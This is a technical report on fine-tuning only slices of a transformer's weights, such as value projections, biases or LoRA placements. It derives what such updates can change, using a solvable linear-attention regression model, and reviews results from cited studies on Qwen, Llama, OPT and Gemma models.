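# Training only a slice of a transformer's weights, and what it shows about where behaviour is stored

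## The parts of a transformer and how training is limited to some of them

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, narrower set of examples, so that it does one task better or answers in a certain manner. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers can freeze most of the weights, which means holding them at their old values, and train only a chosen subset, or slice. They do this mainly to save memory and storage, but the results can also look like evidence about where in the network a behaviour is stored.

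Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned several copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion weights, on 1,000 humanities questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The base model answered 63.6% of the humanities test questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 69.3% in a copy where training could change only the query, key and value projections (three kinds of matrix in the attention layers), and to 70.2% in a copy where it could change only the value projections. The whole test had 1,000 questions across four subject areas, so the gap between the two copies amounts to a few questions.

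The two copies behave about alike on this task. Changing the value projections was enough to produce the new skill, but this does not establish that the skill is stored there. The change may only have brought out something that the frozen weights already contained, and training a slice that this comparison left out, such as the feed-forward layers, might have worked just as well. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the different matrices compute and how freezing some of them affects the training of the rest.

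### The transformer block

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A stack of blocks (32 in this model) then revises the vectors. Each block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream is a channel that does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers.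 After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

An attention layer moves information between token positions. It contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own query, key, value and output projections (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). Let x_i be the residual stream at position i after it has been rescaled by normalisation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation of a single head in three steps.

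1. Every position gets a query, a key and a value: q_i = W_Q x_i, k_i = W_K x_i, v_i = W_V x_i.
2. Position i compares its query with the keys of all positions j up to and including itself: a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d_h). Here d_h is the width of the head, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
3. The head averages the values with those weights and projects the result back to the full width: output_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j.

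The attention layer adds the outputs of all heads to the residual stream at position i. The query and key projections determine which tokens a position attends to, and the value and output projections determine what it copies from them.

A model generates text one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as it does so. Software therefore stores them for every layer in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. Earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache, because steps 2 and 3 use nothing from an earlier position except its key and value. The cache grows with the length of the text, and designers try to keep it small. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 32 query heads for the 8-billion-weight model but only 8 key and value heads, so four query heads share each key and value. Each head is 128 wide, so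 a token's keys in one layer take up 1,024 numbers and its values another 1,024. Over 32 layers, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token, a quarter of what it would hold without the sharing.

The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) processes each position separately. In the older design it has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Llama models use a variant called SwiGLU, which, as *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) sets out, has three:

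FFN(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

W_gate and W_up each expand the vector from 4,096 to 14,336 numbers. SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers and nearly blocks large negative ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. W_down then brings the product back to 4,096 numbers. Ferrando and colleagues report a well-known interpretation of the two-matrix version as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix holds patterns to look for in the residual stream and the second holds what the layer adds when a pattern appears. On this interpretation, the feed-forward layers are a natural place to look for a model's stored facts.

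### Freezing

In ordinary fine-tuning, a program runs the model on a batch of examples and measures how badly it predicts the desired text. This measure is the loss. The program then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Freezing puts a mask on the step:

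θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ u)

Here θ is the list of all weights, η is the learning rate, and u is the change that the training algorithm computes (in the simplest case, the gradient). The mask m has a 1 for every weight in the slice and a 0 for every other weight. It has to be applied to u, not just to the gradient, because many training algorithms also shrink every weight a little at each step, regardless of its gradient.

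The mask stops the frozen weights from moving. It does not take them out of the calculation. Write g_i for the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at position i, just after the attention layer. For one head, the gradient for the value projection is then

∂L/∂W_V = Σ_j (Σ_{i≥j} a_ij W_Oᵀ g_i) x_jᵀ

Every factor on the right-hand side depends on weights outside W_V. All the earlier layers together produce the vector x_j, the query and key projections determine the attention weights a_ij, and W_O appears directly. Backpropagation computes g_i by working backwards from the model's output through every later layer, including the feed-forward layers. Training therefore fits the slice to the network around it. The same slice in a different base model would receive different gradients and end up with different weights.

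With plain gradient descent and the same batch, the first step of value-only training changes W_V exactly as the first step of full training would. From the second step on, the updates to W_V differ, because full training has also changed the other matrices and so computes the gradient for W_V on a different network. A value-only model therefore differs from a fully trained model whose other matrices have been reset to their starting weights. In the value-only model, the value projections may have had to make up for changes that full training would have made elsewhere.

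*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) traces partial training back to ULMFiT (2018), a method that gradually unfreezes a network's layers during fine-tuning. Other researchers later added small trainable modules to a frozen model. Another method, BitFit, trains only the bias terms, which are the constants that some layers add after multiplying by a matrix.

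### LoRA, and two restrictions that are easy to confuse

The most common method for cheap fine-tuning leaves the original matrices untouched and trains an addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it under the name low-rank adaptation. For a frozen matrix W with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the model uses

W' = W + (α/r) BA

where A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The number r is the rank, and it is usually far smaller than d_in or d_out. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so at the beginning W' equals W and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Once training is over, one can add the product into W and run the model at its old speed.

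Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to save space. Applying LoRA with rank 4 to the query and value projections of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, shrank the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The saving in time was much smaller. Training speed on the same model rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per processor, which cut the time per token by about a quarter. This fits the account of gradients above. A training step has a forward pass, a backward pass that carries gradients through the layers, and a calculation of the gradient for each weight, and the three take roughly the same amount of compute. Freezing removes most of the third but leaves the other two. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide for users of its training software, says that LoRA needs about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

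The rank, r, limits what kind of change is possible. Multiplying by A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. The change can therefore respond to at most r directions in the input and can change the output in at most r directions. The choice of which matrices to train is a separate restriction. In a practical guide to LoRA, Sebastian Raschka distinguishes placement, which determines which of the model's transformations training can modify, from rank, which determines how much capacity each modification has.

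Adapters that differ in rank and placement can have the same number of trainable weights. An adapter, meaning the pair A and B for one matrix, has r(d_in + d_out) weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, rank 16 on the value projections alone and rank 1 on all seven matrices of every block both come to 2,621,440 trainable weights. The first setup can change one kind of matrix in sixteen directions, while the second can change all seven kinds in one direction each. To isolate the effect of placement, an experimenter has to adjust the ranks so that the sizes match. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the research post that the Hugging Face guide follows, compares attention-only LoRA at rank 256 with feed-forward-only LoRA at rank 128, which gives each about a quarter of a billion trainable weights.

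The same rank restricts some matrices more than others. Lee and colleagues used LoRA with rank 128 throughout. In Qwen2.5-3B, a value projection has 2,048 inputs but only 256 outputs, so its rank cannot exceed 256, and rank 128 is half the maximum. A query projection in that model has 2,048 outputs, so rank 128 is a sixteenth of the maximum. The copy that Lee and colleagues describe as fully fine-tuned had adapters on the query, key and value projections, while its feed-forward layers stayed frozen. They therefore compared a wider and a narrower slice of the attention weights, both with a limit on rank. Hu and colleagues also confined their study to the attention matrices. They note that coming near to full fine-tuning with LoRA would require adapting every weight matrix, training the biases, and raising the LoRA rank r to the rank of the original matrices.

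### How large each slice is

Slices of the same model can differ in size by a factor of forty or more. For Llama-3.1-8B, we can calculate the number of weights in each slice by multiplying the model's public dimensions. Besides the widths already given, the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) shows a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and no bias terms.

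| Part | Weights per block | Whole model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value projections (4,096 × 1,024) | 4,194,304 | 0.13 billion | 1.7% |
| Key projections (4,096 × 1,024) | 4,194,304 | 0.13 billion | 1.7% |
| Query projections (4,096 × 4,096) | 16,777,216 | 0.54 billion | 6.7% |
| Output projections (4,096 × 4,096) | 16,777,216 | 0.54 billion | 6.7% |
| All attention | 41,943,040 | 1.34 billion | 17% |
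| Feed-forward (3 × 4,096 × 14,336) | 176,160,768 | 5.64 billion | 70% |
| Embedding and unembedding (2 × 128,256 × 4,096) | none | 1.05 billion | 13% |

The normalisation steps add about 266,000 weights, which brings the total to 8.03 billion. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the same total for the model.

The value projections are so small here partly because the query heads share them. In the design that Hu and colleagues assume for GPT-3, all four attention projections are square, and the feed-forward layer has two matrices, each four times as large as an attention projection. The value projection then makes up 8.3% of a block's weights, compared with 1.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. Value-only training can therefore change a much larger share of the weights in an older model than in a newer one.

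Most experiments on slices choose from four options: full training, attention-only, feed-forward-only, and some narrower slice such as the value projections. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) covers all four, with separate runs for each of the four attention projections and for two parts of the feed-forward layer (W_gate with W_up, and W_down). *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) covers the first three, but in models that also take images as input. Its "full" training includes the image encoder and the component that links it to the language model, so the closest match to full training of an ordinary language model is the run that updates only the language model. The size differences in the table affect both studies. Unless the experimenter evens out the sizes, comparing attention-only with feed-forward-only training in Llama-3.1-8B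 also means comparing 1.34 billion trainable weights with 5.64 billion.

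## What a change to the value projections can and cannot do

Within their own layer, the value projections do not affect which tokens a head attends to. Training this small slice can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, partly because the altered heads' outputs affect later layers. The attention formula mostly determines how far such changes can go.

### Reading and copying

Putting the value v_j = W_V x_j into the formula for a head's output gives

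output_i = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The attention weights a_ij are the softmax of the scores

s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_h

The four matrices therefore matter only through two products. Elhage and colleagues call W_Qᵀ W_K, the reading side, the query-key (QK) circuit, and W_O W_V, the copying side, the output-value (OV) circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B each product is a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, but its rank is at most 128 because everything passes through a head 128 numbers wide. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, a scheme called rotary position encoding. This changes the scores but not the split.)

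The way a head's computation is split between W_V and W_O is partly arbitrary. Multiplying W_V by any invertible 128-by-128 matrix and W_O by that matrix's inverse leaves the head's computation unchanged, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model stores some piece of copying in W_V or in W_O. However, training only W_V can change the head in different ways than training only W_O.

A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple parts, chosen so that only a few matter for any given input. In the attention layers, these parts typically spanned several heads. A limit on what one head can do may therefore only weakly limit what the whole layer can do.

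### The immediate effect of a value update

Suppose that training adds ΔW_V to the value projection of one layer and changes nothing else. The layer receives the same vectors x_j as before and computes the same queries and keys, so its attention weights stay the same. The head's output at position i changes by

Δoutput_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O ΔW_V x_j = W_O ΔW_V x̄_i, where x̄_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j

The update thus acts on x̄_i, an average of the token vectors with weights set by the frozen queries and keys. The change in this layer's output is linear in ΔW_V, which is why one can work out the result of value-only training exactly for a simplified kind of attention without the softmax.

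The formula also shows that a value update cannot change the attention weights in its own layer. A token that receives 1% of the attention still contributes only 1% of its altered value. To copy something from that token at full strength, training would have to make ΔW_V respond a hundred times more strongly to tokens of that kind, and every position that attends to such a token would then receive the enlarged copy.

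The update also cannot tailor what a head copies to the position that receives it. Token j supplies the same vector W_O ΔW_V x_j to all later positions, and only the factor a_ij differs between them. Suppose a text mentions France and later contains a question about its capital and another about its currency, and a head attends to "France" from both questions. The update adds the same vector both times, apart from scale. That vector could include information about both answers, but later layers would have to pick out the right one.

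### Later layers attend differently

Let δ_i be the change that the value update makes to the residual stream at position i. Leaving out normalisation and the constant √d_h, the score in a later attention layer becomes

(x_i + δ_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (x_j + δ_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j + δ_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j + x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K δ_j + δ_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K δ_j

Here x, W_Q and W_K belong to the later layer. The term with δ_i alone comes from a changed query, the term with δ_j alone from a changed key, and the last term from both together. The query and key projections therefore produce new attention weights even though they are frozen. In a 32-layer model, value-only training can redirect attention in the 31 layers after the first. The first layer's attention stays exactly the same on a given text, but it changes once the model generates a different token, because the text is then different.

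Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared once in the text, show why such handoffs matter. Elhage and colleagues found them only in models with at least two attention layers. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of notes on that work, explains that an earlier head marks how tokens relate to each other and a later head uses the mark to find the token to copy. If value training altered the mark, the later head would attend elsewhere even though its own weights had not changed.

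The later head's key for token j changes by W_K δ_j, so any part of δ_j that W_K maps to zero has no effect on that head's scores. Value-only training can change whether a token matches the head's existing queries, but it cannot give a frozen head a new rule for comparing queries with keys.

### When a value update is a steering vector

Suppose ΔW_V x_j comes out as roughly the same vector c for every token. Since the attention weights at each position add up to one, the change in the head's output is

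Σ_j a_ij W_O c = W_O c

The head adds W_O c at every position, whatever it attends to. W_O c therefore acts as a steering vector, a fixed vector researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour, such as answering more truthfully.

Most value updates contain a part that is the same for every text. If we write each token vector as x_j = m + r_j, where m is the average over many tokens and r_j is the remainder, the change splits into a constant W_O ΔW_V m and a sum Σ_j a_ij W_O ΔW_V r_j that depends on the text. If the constant part accounts for most of the new behaviour, value-only training has taught the model a general tendency, and the attention pattern hardly matters. One could test this by replacing the trained update with its constant part and measuring how much of the new behaviour remains.

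Adding constant vectors to a few attention heads can greatly improve a model's accuracy on some tasks. In *LOFIT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) selected a few per cent of a model's heads, trained one vector for each, and added it to the head's output before W_O. This has the same form as a bias on the head's values. They used at most 500 training examples per task. With 3% of the heads of Llama 2-7B, the share of exactly correct answers to two-step questions about family relationships rose from 64.7% to 89.7%. On questions that required reasoning from an invented fact in the prompt, it rose from 18.9% to 73.4%. Across seven tasks, the method performed about as well as LoRA with 20 to 200 times fewer trained parameters. A constant vector cannot copy a fact from a particular token, so the frozen weights must have done the reading and reasoning in these tasks, and the vectors mainly led the model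 to use abilities it already had.

### Training only the biases

Some models add a bias to each query, key and value. The effect of a bias takes one line to derive, which makes the difference between reading and copying easy to see.

- A key bias b changes the score of token j from q_i · k_j to q_i · k_j + q_i · b. The extra term is the same for all j, and the softmax ignores a constant added to all scores, so the bias has no effect.
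- A query bias adds b · k_j, which differs between tokens and does change the attention weights.
- A value bias changes the average from Σ_j a_ij v_j to Σ_j a_ij v_j + b. It passes through in full.

The extra term does not cancel with rotary position encoding, because it depends on the distance between positions i and j. A key bias can therefore make a head favour tokens at certain distances.

In *BEFT*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026) trained each kind of bias separately on small training sets. Two of their models were from the OPT family, which does not use rotary encoding. The table gives their results on SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, and on SQuAD, where it answers questions about a passage.

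| What they trained | OPT-1.3B, SST-2 | OPT-1.3B, SQuAD | OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | OPT-6.7B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5 | 27.2 | 61.2 | 36.5 |
| Key biases | 53.5 | 24.2 | 61.2 | 37.4 |
| Query biases | 72.7 | 69.3 | 80.3 | 75.5 |
| Value biases | 93.1 | 79.8 | 95.2 | 86.9 |
| LoRA | 93.6 | 79.7 | 95.1 | 85.7 |

The key-bias scores match the algebra, since they are within three points of the untrained model's scores on all eleven tasks that Huang and colleagues ran with these models. Training only the value biases gives scores close to LoRA's on the two tasks in the table, although these biases make up only 0.004% of the weights in OPT-1.3B.

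Query biases do much worse than value biases here, but this may reflect the small training sets more than a lack of capacity. Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data with an older model, BERT. On a small sample of SST-2, the value biases reached 85.8% and the query biases 80.0%. On the full training set, they reached 88.4% and 88.1%.

A value bias b has the same effect as a bias of W_O b on the output projection, so an output bias can reproduce anything a value bias does. Over five runs on SST-2 with OPT-1.3B, training value biases averaged 93.1% and training output biases averaged 93.0%. The scores agree because the two slices allow nearly the same changes, so we can't use them to tell which slice holds the skill.

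### Training the output projection instead

For whole matrices the match is looser. If training changes only W_O, the head's output changes by

Δoutput_i = ΔW_O W_V x̄_i

compared with W_O ΔW_V x̄_i for a value update. Both leave the layer's attention weights alone and both work on the same average x̄_i, but they have opposite restrictions. A value update can respond to any direction in the residual stream, while the head can still write only in the directions that W_O already covers, at most 128 of them. An output update can write in any direction but can use only the 128 numbers that W_V extracts.

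If a head's value projection discards all information about the language of a text, training only W_O cannot make that head copy the language, but training W_V can. A later layer may also respond to a direction that the head's W_O never writes in. Training W_O can make the head write in that direction, but training only W_V cannot. A value update to another head in the same layer may reach that direction, but that head has its own attention pattern and so copies from other tokens. Training both matrices removes both restrictions and adds a term ΔW_O ΔW_V x̄_i, which neither update produces alone.

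A value update also changes the values in that layer's KV cache, whereas an output update affects only the caches of later layers.

### Why value projections often learn faster

Queries and keys affect the output only through the softmax. Let u_j = W_O v_j be what the head would write if it attended to token j alone, and let g_i be the gradient of the loss at position i, as before. The gradient with respect to a score is then

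∂L/∂s_ij = a_ij (g_i · u_j − Σ_k a_ik g_i · u_k)

The bracket compares token j with the average over all tokens. If the head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the average is close to that token's own value, so its bracket is close to zero. For every other token, the factor a_ij is close to zero. With two tokens, the gradient for the first simplifies to a(1 − a)(g_i · u_1 − g_i · u_2), where a is the attention on it. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when attention is evenly split and 0.0099 when it is split 99 to 1, about 25 times smaller. The gradient for W_V contains a_ij without the factor 1 − a, so it stays large however concentrated the attention is.

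Huang and colleagues use this argument to explain the advantage of value biases. To support it, they measured attention weights on 1,000 samples and found that most were close to zero. In one example with OPT-1.3B, attention in most layers went largely to the first token, a marker that opens every text. Heads that attend this way have weak gradients for queries and keys. They also tend to turn a value update into a steering vector, because the marker's vectors, and therefore its altered value, are the same in every text.

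Weights with small gradients still move at a normal pace in most fine-tuning, because Adam and its variants divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. But the softmax derivative also determines how much the output responds to a change in the attention scores. A head that attends 99% to one token needs a large change in its scores before it copies anything noticeably different.

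Yao, Qian and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism*. If all the matrices start near zero, the gradient for W_K contains the factor W_Q and the gradient for W_Q contains W_K, so both gradients are tiny. The gradient for W_V contains the attention weights, which add up to one no matter how small the matrices are. This is a good account of training from scratch, but it applies less well to fine-tuning, where W_Q and W_K start at their pretrained values, far from zero.

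Yao and colleagues recommend giving W_V a higher learning rate than W_Q and W_K. In their tests with RoBERTa-base (an older model similar to BERT) and Llama-3.1-8B, such settings gave the best accuracy. But the ratio can easily be too high. When they trained the full query and value matrices of RoBERTa-base with a value rate four times the query rate, accuracy on the three-way classification task MNLI fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. With LoRA, the same ratio gave 87%. A comparison of slices at a single learning rate may therefore partly measure which slice that rate suits.

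### Which matrices move in full fine-tuning

Even if value projections learn faster, they do not always change the most when all weights are trained. Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues (2026), in *TopoTuner*, fully fine-tuned three models and ranked their attention projections by average relative change, meaning the change in each weight divided by its original size. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 28 of the 30 most changed matrices in Llama-3.1-8B were value or output projections. The number was 17 in Mistral-7B and zero in Qwen3-8B, where all 30 were query or key projections. On three other datasets, value and output projections took 27 to 29 of the top 30 places in Llama and Mistral, but at most 8 in Qwen.

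The tendency to change the copying matrices most therefore does not hold for all transformers. The measure also has a weakness, because a weight that starts near zero shows a large relative change after a small step.

How far a matrix moves during training is also a poor guide to whether it needs to be trained. Erol and colleagues used a second measure of movement, based on how a matrix's rows cluster before and after training, to choose which matrices to freeze in later runs. Freezing those that had moved most worked better than freezing those that had moved least. In Llama, they trained only value and output projections, leaving out the three of each kind that had moved most, and scored higher on MMLU than with full fine-tuning. In Qwen, they did the same with only query and key projections and came within half a point of full fine-tuning, so training only those kinds of projection can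 be enough too.

### Shared and missing value projections

The derivations so far assume that each head has its own W_V. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each W_V, so the same ΔW_V applies to all four, though each has its own attention pattern and W_O. Training W_V therefore cannot change what one head copies without affecting the other three, whereas training W_O can change each head's output separately.

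Sharing values between heads also narrows the range of steering vectors. A constant change to the values of one layer has 1,024 free numbers, so the vectors it can add lie in a space of at most 1,024 dimensions out of 4,096. A bias on the output projection could add any vector. Huang and colleagues found a match between value and output biases in OPT, where each head has its own values, but that match would not fully hold here.

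Most layers in Google's Gemma 4 models are local, with attention limited to a window of recent tokens, and the rest are global. According to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), the 31-billion-weight version has 50 local layers, in which 32 query heads share 16 sets of keys and values, and 10 global layers, in which they share only 4. In all but the two smallest models, the global layers reuse keys as values, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), so they have no separate value projection to train. The model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, likewise describes "unified Keys and Values" in those layers.

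*v_proj does not exist on 5 of the 30 layers*, a practitioner's report written by the AI model Claude, quotes the code of the 26-billion-weight version and works through the consequences. In that version's five global layers, the model uses the output of the key projection as the value, taken before the keys are normalised and rotated. A LoRA setup that names the value projections attaches to the other 25 layers and gives no warning about the five it misses. Value-only training therefore leaves the copying weights unchanged in the only layers that can attend directly to tokens more than 1,024 positions back. Conversely, training "only queries and keys" also changes what the heads copy in the global layers.

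Gemma 4's code rescales every query, key and value to a standard length. A value update can therefore change a value vector's direction but not its length, so it cannot offset a low attention weight by making the token's value vector longer. With this rescaling, the formula for Δoutput_i needs a correction and is only approximate, even for small updates. Qwen3 rescales queries and keys, so updates to its W_Q and W_K can change only the direction of those vectors. This is one difference between Qwen3 and the other two models in the study by Erol and colleagues, but their measurements don't show whether it explains the different pattern of movement.

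The two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, keep separate value projections, but 20 of the 35 layers in E2B and 18 of the 42 in E4B reuse keys and values from an earlier layer. Value-only training can therefore directly change the values of 15 layers in E2B, and a change to one layer's values also affects any later layers that reuse them.

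## A small model in which value-only training can be solved exactly

A formula can give the weights at which training will end up for a single attention layer without the softmax, but not for a full transformer. Lee and colleagues used this simplified layer to compare how value-only training and training the whole layer affect in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A prompt with examples is called few-shot, and a prompt with only the question is called zero-shot. People often fine-tune a model to do a task zero-shot, and the model may then get worse at learning other tasks from examples.

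### The task and the model

The task is linear regression. Each problem has a hidden vector θ with d entries. An input x is a list of d random numbers, and its answer y is θ·x plus random noise with variance σ². The prompt contains n examples (x_j, y_j) with the same θ, followed by a new input x whose answer the model must predict. The formulas below assume that the entries of x are independent and have variance one, but the theorems also cover correlated inputs.

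Each example is one token, and so is the question, which has a zero in the place of its answer. The layer has a value matrix V and a single matrix Q that merges the query and key projections. Only one entry of the output counts as the prediction, and for this entry the attention formula reduces to

ŷ = 1/(n+1) · Σ_j (v·x_j + w y_j) s_j, where s_j = q + x_jᵀ A x + y_j (b·x)

The sum runs over all n + 1 tokens, including the question. The vector v and the number w are parts of V and determine what the layer copies from each token. The number q, the matrix A and the vector b are parts of Q and determine the score s_j, which measures how strongly the layer attends to token j. Without the softmax, scores can be negative and need not add up to one.

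The error is the average squared difference between ŷ and y. It cannot fall below σ² because the noise is unpredictable. A model that always predicts zero has an error of σ² + |θ|², where |θ|² is called the signal. Lee and colleagues used d = 5, σ² = 0.1 and a signal of 1 in their experiments, so a perfect model has an error of 0.1 and one that always predicts zero has an error of 1.1.

### Pretraining

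Pretraining uses a new random θ for every prompt, so the model cannot memorise a task and has to work out θ from the examples. If the pretraining prompts are very long, the best weights are w = 1 and A = I (the identity matrix), with v, q and b all zero. The prediction is then

ŷ = 1/(n+1) · Σ_j y_j (x_j·x)

The layer compares the question with each example and adds up the examples' answers, weighted by similarity. As n grows, this sum approaches θ·x for any θ, and the error falls to 0.1. A, which is part of Q, does the comparison, and the value matrix only passes the answers through.

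With no examples, the model predicts zero and its error is 1.1. Adding a few examples increases the error because the sum is still very noisy. With the numbers above, one example gives an error of about 1.98, and the model needs at least five to bring the error below 1.1.

### Training the whole layer

Fine-tuning then teaches the model one particular task, θ₀, with zero-shot prompts. The question is now the only token and the place for its answer holds a zero, so the prediction simplifies to

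ŷ = (v·x)(q + xᵀ A x)

To reach the minimum error of 0.1, this has to equal θ₀·x for every x. The second factor must therefore be the same for all inputs, which is impossible when A = I, because xᵀAx is then |x|². Lee and colleagues give the solution v = kθ₀, q = 1/k and A = 0, for any positive k. The task vector is now in V, and the model no longer makes the comparison it used to learn from examples.

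With A = 0, the layer gives every token the same score. Adding examples to the prompt makes the question's contribution shrink to (θ₀·x)/(n+1), while the examples' own contributions average out to zero. As the number of examples grows, the prediction approaches zero and the error approaches 1.1, so examples hurt the fully trained model even on θ₀, the task it has mastered. (The paper's discussion of this case gives the error's limit as 1, which leaves out the noise.)

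This outcome depends on q being allowed to differ from zero. Earlier versions of the model fixed q at zero, which would make the zero-shot prediction a cubic function of x, so training could not make it equal θ₀·x. The outcome also depends on starting gradient descent from the pretrained model, where b is zero. The zero-shot loss does not depend on b, which only matters when the prompt contains answers, so gradient descent leaves b at zero. Some weights with a nonzero b have the same perfect zero-shot score and can still use examples of θ₀.

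### Training only the value matrix

If Q stays frozen at its pretrained value, the question attends to itself with a score of |x|². The best v points in the direction of θ₀, so we can write v = cθ₀ and look for the best c. The prediction is

ŷ = c (θ₀·x)|x|²

For normally distributed inputs, the average of (θ₀·x)²|x|² is (d+2)|θ₀|², and the average of (θ₀·x)²|x|⁴ is (d+2)(d+4)|θ₀|². The error is therefore

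σ² + |θ₀|² [(d+2)(d+4)c² − 2(d+2)c + 1]

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = 1/(d+4). The bracket is then 2/(d+4), so with d = 5 the error is 0.1 + 2/9 ≈ 0.322. A figure caption in the paper gives 3.1, which does not match the paper's formula. Value-only training here removes seven ninths of the error that training could remove. The rest remains because |x|² varies between inputs and a fixed c cannot correct for that. In high dimensions |x|² varies little relative to its size, so the remaining error is small.

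The frozen comparison still works when the prompt contains examples. With many of them, the prediction approaches

ŷ = (θ₀/(d+4) + wθ)·x

where θ is the task that the examples show. With w = 1, the model gets the new task right except for a small leftover of θ₀, which adds 1/(d+4)² = 1/81 to the error whatever the new task is. The zero-shot loss has no influence on w, because w multiplies an answer of zero. Lee and colleagues also tried adding a few-shot loss on θ₀, which does affect w. For long prompts it moves w to 8/9, where the leftover cancels on θ₀ but doubles on the opposite task, −θ₀.

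| What training changes | Zero-shot error on θ₀ | Few-shot error on θ₀ | Few-shot error on −θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained model) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| V and Q | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| V only, w = 1 | 0.322 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| V only, with a few-shot loss | 0.322 | 0.1 | 0.149 |

The few-shot columns are limits for infinitely many examples, but the contrast is nearly as large for short prompts. Lee and colleagues trained real models of this kind with 20 examples per prompt, and the measured errors matched their formulas. In that setting, w starts at 0.77 instead of 1. With 20 examples of θ₀, the formulas give an error of about 0.35 for the pretrained model, 0.34 after value-only training and 1.4 after training the whole layer. Models with two heads, or with separate query and key matrices, behaved similarly.

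At d = 5, the zero-shot scores differ enough to tell the two kinds of training apart. At d = 100, the zero-shot errors are 0.119 and 0.1, a difference that a noisy test could easily miss, but the few-shot errors are still about 0.1 and 1.1. Testing only the target task would therefore make the two models look alike, even though one has lost the ability to learn from examples.

The value matrices produced by the two kinds of training are not interchangeable, even though both contain θ₀. Lee and colleagues describe their fully trained model with k = 0.52. If we copied its V into the pretrained model, the prediction would be 0.52(θ₀·x)|x|², with a coefficient almost five times the best one, 1/9. The error would be about 10.9, ten times that of the untouched pretrained model. Copying only Q would not help, because the pretrained v is zero and the model would still predict zero. For the same reason,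 training only Q cannot improve the zero-shot score.

### The test on a language model

Lee and colleagues ran the Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct experiment from the beginning of this report to check whether a real language model shows the same pattern. The training data included reasoning written by another model, GPT-4.1 mini. For each slice, they tried five learning rates and kept the model with the best zero-shot accuracy on humanities questions. They then tested the models with no examples and with seven. The table shows percentage accuracy on humanities questions and on science and mathematics (STEM) questions, which the models had not been fine-tuned on.

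| What they trained | Humanities, 0 examples | Humanities, 7 examples | STEM, 0 examples | STEM, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Query only | 66.1 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| Key only | 66.4 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 74.1 |
| Value only | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Value only, with a few-shot loss | 69.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |

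The two models have similar zero-shot scores on humanities but differ when the prompt contains examples. In that setting, training all three projections lowered scores by 4.1 points on humanities and 5.1 on STEM, while value-only training lowered them by 2.4 and 0.4. On social science, however, value-only training lowered scores slightly more (2.5 points against 2.1).

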